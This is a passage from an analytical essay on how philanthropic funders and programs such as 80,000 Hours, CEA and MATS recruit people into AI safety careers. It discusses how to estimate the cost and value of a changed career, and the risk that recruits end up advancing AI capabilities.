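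His main argument was that the two terms lead to different priorities. If a disaster kills 99 percent of 8 billion people, 80 million survive. Extinction would be slightly worse than that to someone who cares only about people alive today, but it could be vastly worse to a longtermist, because the survivors might rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. A longtermist might also prefer to make a surviving civilization better instead of making survival more likely, and the language of catastrophe hardly covers that goal.

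Barnes also suspected that if longtermism turned out to be false, helping people and animals alive today would do more good than preventing catastrophes. Impartial altruists should then switch, but people who had gone straight into careers on catastrophic risk might not. Ian David Moss disagreed, saying that in rough estimates by his organization, the Effective Institutions Project, catastrophe prevention was hard to beat even over a ten-year horizon, for anyone willing to accept wide uncertainty. The estimates did not include animal welfare, which was the comparison Barnes had in mind.

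Zabel replied two days later that some of these downsides deserved a lot of weight, and repeated that she wanted to keep the effective altruism route strong. She did not address the difference between 99 and 100 percent. She denied that public relations was her main motive, noting that she had drafted her memo in summer 2022. FTX had not yet collapsed, so the scandal can't explain her original argument, although it may have influenced how other organizations received it. She said that people doing outreach had often been trying to interest others in catastrophic risk or AI all along, and used less accurate terms out of habit. She favored the new term more strongly by then because she had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

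Nobody in the exchange could show which message recruits better. David Moss, of the research organization Rethink Priorities, knew of no study comparing the messages directly, and said that when his team tested messages for other organizations, the results were often surprising. He was seeking funding to run such a study.

### What the program and its grantees did

In Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for outreach projects, Bergal and Zabel hoped that effective altruism and longtermism would become "routine parts of conversation in intellectual spaces". By late 2025, the program had replaced that call with two others. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers courses, events, groups and media, and its reasons for funding them don't involve effective altruism or longtermism. Its examples include a retreat for law students and a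 conference for economists, two groups that a general course on effective altruism might never reach.

Coefficient Giving's other call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, also covers effective altruism, biosecurity and forecasting, and gives the main effective altruism conferences as an example of past funding. The program prefers that applicants with AI projects use the first call, but their choice is unlikely to affect the decision. The program therefore allowed recruiting directly into AI safety without making applicants choose a philosophy. In 2026 it was still funding effective altruism organizations alongside AI safety ones, and Bergal wanted large events for newcomers to AI risk, modeled on the effective altruism conferences. The program has not published how it divides its money between the two approaches, so outsiders can't tell whether the shift was as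 moderate as Zabel proposed.

Two of its largest grantees have made opposite choices. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the charity would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It would do less to build the effective altruism community and little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. The charity said its values had not changed, and it still wants people in AI careers to use ideas from effective altruism, especially in jobs where they could do great harm by accident. It said it would reconsider if it learned more about the likely course of AI or about its own effectiveness. It first justified the change by the possibility of AGI by 2030. It has kept the strategy but changed that date to "within the next decade", and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive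 between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided to keep focusing on the principles of effective altruism, although its board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive. Robinson argued that funders should support both approaches and that CEA was well suited to this one. He says in CEA's early 2026 report, *Building sustainable momentum*, that the number of people engaging with its programs grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, after declining in the previous two years. Effective altruism can evidently still attract people, but these figures don't show how many of them will change careers or work on AI. CEA also does some work specifically for AI, including a Transformative AI Fund that its grantmaking arm, EA Funds, launched with about $1 million.

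### How newcomers now meet the field

In 2022, Zabel predicted that if advanced AI began to seem imminent, introducing people to AI safety through effective altruism would look increasingly convoluted. Four years later, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reported that newcomers more often encounter AI safety right away. She thought that before 2023, many more of the people doing valuable work had come through effective altruism.

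University groups have changed in a similar way. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organizers at 13 groups, puts the number of AI safety groups at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. MacAskill says these groups are displacing effective altruism groups on many campuses.

Adam Kaufman, one of Bergal's interviewees, entered AI safety directly. He already thought superintelligent AI would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety team, made most of his close friends there, and met Shlegeris at one of its retreats. He then did MATS and took a job at Redwood. He thinks he probably wouldn't have seriously considered such a career without the group. Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, started by helping to organize the effective altruism group at his university in Australia.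 He credits it with introducing him to AI safety and giving him field-building experience.

Cases like Kaufman's weaken the argument that people rarely enter the field without effective altruism, but they don't show that direct recruits are as committed, or as willing to change their minds, as the people who came before them. Bergal gave no figures for the change, and her team's 2023 survey was too early to capture it. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so many people may have become worried about AI without any recruiter changing the message. The two routes also overlap, because many AI safety groups began as offshoots of effective altruism groups. Some people who never took an interest in effective altruism may have found the field only because an effective altruist had started a group on their campus.

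## Estimating what a grant changed and what a career costs

The most explicit figure Open Philanthropy's field-building program has published for the cost of changing a career comes from a $1,125,000 grant to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that the charity had historically spent about £472 per weighted plan change, the charity's unit for a career altered by its advice.

80,000 Hours intended one unit to be about as valuable as one new Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10 percent of one's income to effective charities. It scored much smaller changes as 0.1 and much larger ones as 10. By November 2016 it had counted about 1,500 units since its founding in 2011, about 900 of them in 2016. The average cost was £472 per unit, so one person's change cost £4,720 if it scored 10 and about £47 if it scored 0.1.

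Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had followed the charity for several years. He spot-checked its records of individual cases and was fairly confident that at least half of the units were meaningful and valuable. If exactly half were, and the rest were worth nothing, each meaningful unit cost £944 (£472 ÷ 0.5).

Some of those changes might have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy thought a significant portion of the units came from people who would have made similar plans at around the same time because of other parts of the effective altruism community. It didn't say how many of these people Beckstead had already excluded. If, hypothetically, they made up a third of the half he considered meaningful, the price would rise again to £1,416. Open Philanthropy also found some of the charity's documents "salesy", and thought many of its biggest successes came from networking that would be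 hard to expand. Beckstead was unsure whether future plan changes would cost the same as past ones, and the future cost matters more to a funder than the historical average.

Beckstead still expected a good return, and another grant from that year helps explain why. In *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.4 billion in pledges would lead to at least $150 million in donations that would not have happened without CEA. Beckstead's forecasts imply that about 2,500 people had pledged, so each pledge was worth roughly $60,000 in extra donations. If a plan change was as valuable as a pledge, its cost of £944 (about $1,200 at the time) was a fiftieth of its value. Halving the number of plan changes therefore made little difference to the decision. But the donations would arrive over decades, and 80,000 Hours itself had chosen to equate a plan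 change with a pledge.

Open Philanthropy also published forecasts with the grant, including a 66 percent chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 units in 2017 and a 33 percent chance that it would claim at least 2,400. These forecasts could test whether the charity's own count would grow, but could not show how many of the changes the charity had caused.

### When the published estimates stopped

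Open Philanthropy had already decided that its next grant would be the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or enough to bring the charity's bank balance to $3.75 million. It expected to give at least $750,000, but other donors gave less than that, so in 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $510,000. The formula limited the charity's dependence on one funder and did not include the number or cost of plan changes.

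Later grants were larger and came with less explanation. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* lists $4,795,803 over two years. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave $3,457,284, saying that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced a further $6.6 million without giving its reasons. Of these five grants, Open Philanthropy published a cost per plan change only for the one from 2017.

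*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers read and discussed material from several grantees. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It used this process because it had found it hard to judge how large each grant should be, and did not think it understood the grantees well enough to hold them properly to account. It also warned that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had been deeper than they were. Averaging several people's judgments can reduce the effect of one person's mistake, but it doesn't produce a grant amount that an outsider can check. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to its grantmaking teams.

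A different team at the same funder still makes explicit estimates. In *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), Coefficient Giving's Effective Giving & Careers team announced about $13 million for 28 organizations, many in global health and development. It judged career-advising and fellowship programs in six countries by how many moves into high-impact work they could produce for their budgets. Across most of the grants, it expected about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, though it called the estimates early and uncertain. It did not publish the expected number of career changes or the cost of each. Five months earlier, in *Going Bigger* (2026), the team had listed how much to value different kinds of career change as an open question, and the $5,500 estimate depends heavily on the answer.

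### What a career might be worth

The 2020 survey's guideline was that advisers should be willing to forgo a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization in order to keep a nominee in the field. This gives a rough figure for the value of a whole career.

The guideline was a rough minimum for inclusion, and Open Philanthropy never presented it as an official price for a career. Rose expected advisers to interpret it quite differently. The figure also depends on how much good a donation can do. When money is plentiful and good projects are few, an adviser should be willing to give up more dollars to keep a capable person.

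An invented example shows how the figure might be used. Suppose a program costs $1 million and 20 of its graduates enter the field. Dividing the cost by the number of graduates gives $50,000 each, a third of the advisers' threshold. But a funder wants to know what the program changed. Assume that a career lasts 20 years and that the program affected the graduates as follows:

| Effect of the program | Graduates | Share of a career added to each | Careers added |
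|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have entered otherwise | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Entered two years sooner | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| No effect | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 4.8 |

The program added the equivalent of 4.8 careers at about $208,000 each, more than four times the simple figure and well above the $150,000 threshold. If six graduates rather than four would not have entered the field without the program, and only six were unaffected, it would have added 6.8 careers at about $147,000 each. Whether the cost per added career falls below the threshold therefore depends on what two graduates would have done without the program, which they may not know themselves.

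Even an accurate count of careers wouldn't show how much value a program produced, because careers differ so much in value. In the 2020 survey, most respondents received a weight below 100, but a few received far higher ones. If every career in the example is worth $150,000, the program has produced $720,000 of value for its $1 million. Suppose instead that one graduate's career is worth $3 million. If that graduate would not have entered the field otherwise, the program has produced about $3.6 million of value. If the program had no effect on that graduate, the total is still $720,000. The cost per career is $208,000 in all three cases.

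An evaluator should therefore spend more effort on the few graduates who seem exceptional than on refining the estimate for the average graduate. Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS could matter more to an assessment of MATS than dozens of ordinary placements. Giving it that much weight, however, makes the assessment depend heavily on one founder's memory and on whether the evaluator is right about the value of his organization.

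### Counting hours instead of dollars

The $1 million in the example doesn't fully account for the time of mentors, organizers and grantmakers. They could have done other useful work, and their pay may not reflect how much that work was worth. In 2022, Zabel considered committed people scarcer than money and began to judge some grants mainly by their time-effectiveness, meaning the useful output per hour of those people's time.

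Zabel contrasted 80,000 Hours' advisers, who spend many skilled hours helping people change their plans, with scholarships, which give students money and need much less labor. She expected programs that spend money directly, as scholarships do, to achieve less per dollar, but thought they could achieve more per hour of work.

The choice depends on the value of an hour of skilled work. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an advising program costs $100,000 and takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, while a scholarship program costs $400,000 and takes 100 hours, and that each changes four careers. Advising is four times as effective per dollar, but scholarships are ten times as effective per hour. The scholarships cost $300,000 more but save 900 hours, so they are the better choice if an hour is worth more than about $333 beyond what the program already pays for it.

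Zabel said that ideally she would have a rate like this that she trusted, so she could add hours and dollars together. Without one, she assumed that hours would usually matter more. She applied this assumption mainly to new programs offering short-term support to individuals, and still thought that funding organizations such as 80,000 Hours often did more good per dollar. When money became scarcer after FTX collapsed, the extra cost of scholarships should have counted for more. By 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, there were again large sums that people had yet to find uses for, which strengthens the case for saving time.

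Zabel's team also had limited time. She wrote that grantmakers probably learn much less from evaluating a grantee for the fifth time than for the first. By then she thought most of the grants her team wanted to make would clear the funding bar, so more investigation would seldom change the decision. Grantmakers can also spend a long time on borderline cases, where the choice matters least because the grant is expected to do about as much good as the next-best use of the money. Zabel acknowledged that a closer look can reveal that a grant is excellent or harmful, but thought this was rare.

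Zabel also distrusted the amount of money granted as a measure of success. Her impression, for which she gave no data, was that even among grants good enough to fund, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If so, moving $1 million from the worst group to the best could achieve as much as finding another $9 million for the worst.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with spending less time on evaluation. If grants differ tenfold, a funder gains a lot by learning which are best, even when all of them deserve funding. Zabel would rather look for new opportunities than rank familiar ones, but to find more grants like her best ones, she has to know what made them so good. Her argument is more persuasive against repeatedly checking whether a known grantee qualifies for funding than against studying which programs work best.

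Zabel warned of measurability bias, a preference for grants that come with impressive numbers or credentials. Colleagues and donors may praise a grantmaker for reaching huge audiences or working with famous people, but pay little attention to a few long conversations that resolve one exceptional person's doubts. On reflection, Zabel leaned slightly toward work like those conversations. She expected the bias to get worse as her team grew, because she would have to rely more on metrics and less on her own knowledge of each project.

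The 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours shows how this can happen. Open Philanthropy thought many of the charity's biggest successes came from networking, but the part of the grant it tied to results was for marketing. It would release about $375,000 for a second year only if the first went well. It hoped to see more plan changes, but would also consider newsletter subscriptions and workshop attendance, which are easier to count. In 2026, the Effective Giving & Careers team similarly questioned whether it was favoring donations over careers because donations give quicker feedback.

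Zabel thought she had asked grantees for too much information for too long, and regretted not arguing harder for promising grants with little evidence behind them. A funder that relies more on judgment can support valuable work that nobody knows how to measure, but it can also keep funding people it likes long after a count of their results would have raised doubts.

### Careers that do harm

All these calculations assume that a new career in the field does some good. Some recruits may do harm, most obviously by helping to make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. A commenter on Bergal's essay called this their main concern about capacity-building, though they didn't know how large the effect was.

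Kidd replied that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Kidd, puts the total number of alumni at 446. If all of them worked in either safety or capabilities, about 50 would be in capabilities.

Kidd thought a program would probably break even if it produced one typical new safety researcher for every 100 typical capabilities researchers, although he didn't consider a ratio of one to ten crazy. The eight safety jobs would do 800 times as much good as the one capabilities job does harm at the first ratio, and 80 times as much at the second. He had become more optimistic since 2023 but did not explain why. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023), MATS valued one more safety researcher as much as five to ten capabilities researchers,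 because safety had more easy problems left to solve and most capabilities researchers did unimportant work.

Another commenter tried to justify such ratios with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each group increases the first by 5 percent and the second by 50 percent. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. An extra safety researcher may therefore plausibly matter more than an extra capabilities researcher. But this doesn't prove that the program reduces risk, because the harm from slightly faster AI development could still outweigh the benefit of much more safety research.

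This judgment can substantially change the estimated cost per career. Suppose the earlier $1 million program also leads two people into capabilities who would otherwise have worked outside AI. If each does 1 percent as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good, the program's total falls from 4.8 careers to 4.78 and the cost per career barely changes. If each does as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good, the total falls to 2.8 and the cost rises to about $357,000. Kidd's ratios describe typical researchers, but one alumnus who founded a leading AI company could do far more harm than a typical capabilities researcher, just as one exceptional safety researcher could account for most of a program's value.

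MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. Half or more were graduate students in subjects such as machine learning and mathematics, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI. If an alumnus would have gone into capabilities regardless, MATS didn't cause the resulting harm. But an evaluator should apply the same test to the benefits and leave out alumni who would have found safety jobs without MATS.

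It can also be hard to say which jobs belong on which side. In the interview, Kidd discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models safer, but it also made them much more useful and helped start the commercial boom. Kidd was unsure whether it had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway.

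Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, would instead judge programs by the incentives people have in the places the programs send them. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that capacity-building had done more harm than good overall if it gets the blame for the leading AI companies. But he thought some programs were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. In his view, the bad ones mostly send people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power for themselves, while the good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He called this the best short test he had, though he didn't consider it complete.

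By that test, a safety job at an AI company might count against a program, while under Kidd's ratio it would count in the program's favor. Two evaluators could therefore agree about where every graduate works and still disagree about whether the program does good. Kidd did not say how many of the safety jobs were at AI companies.

On the charge about AI companies, Bergal doubted that the world would have gained much useful time without the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risk, and thought it would have faced the same risks "more blindly". She expected future programs to speed up AI much less than earlier ones might have, because so many people and so much money now enter the industry for other reasons. If she is right, a new grant could be worthwhile even if capacity-building's overall record is bad.

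She also agreed that some programs do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She urged even skeptics to judge each program separately, but offered no test for telling good programs from bad ones.
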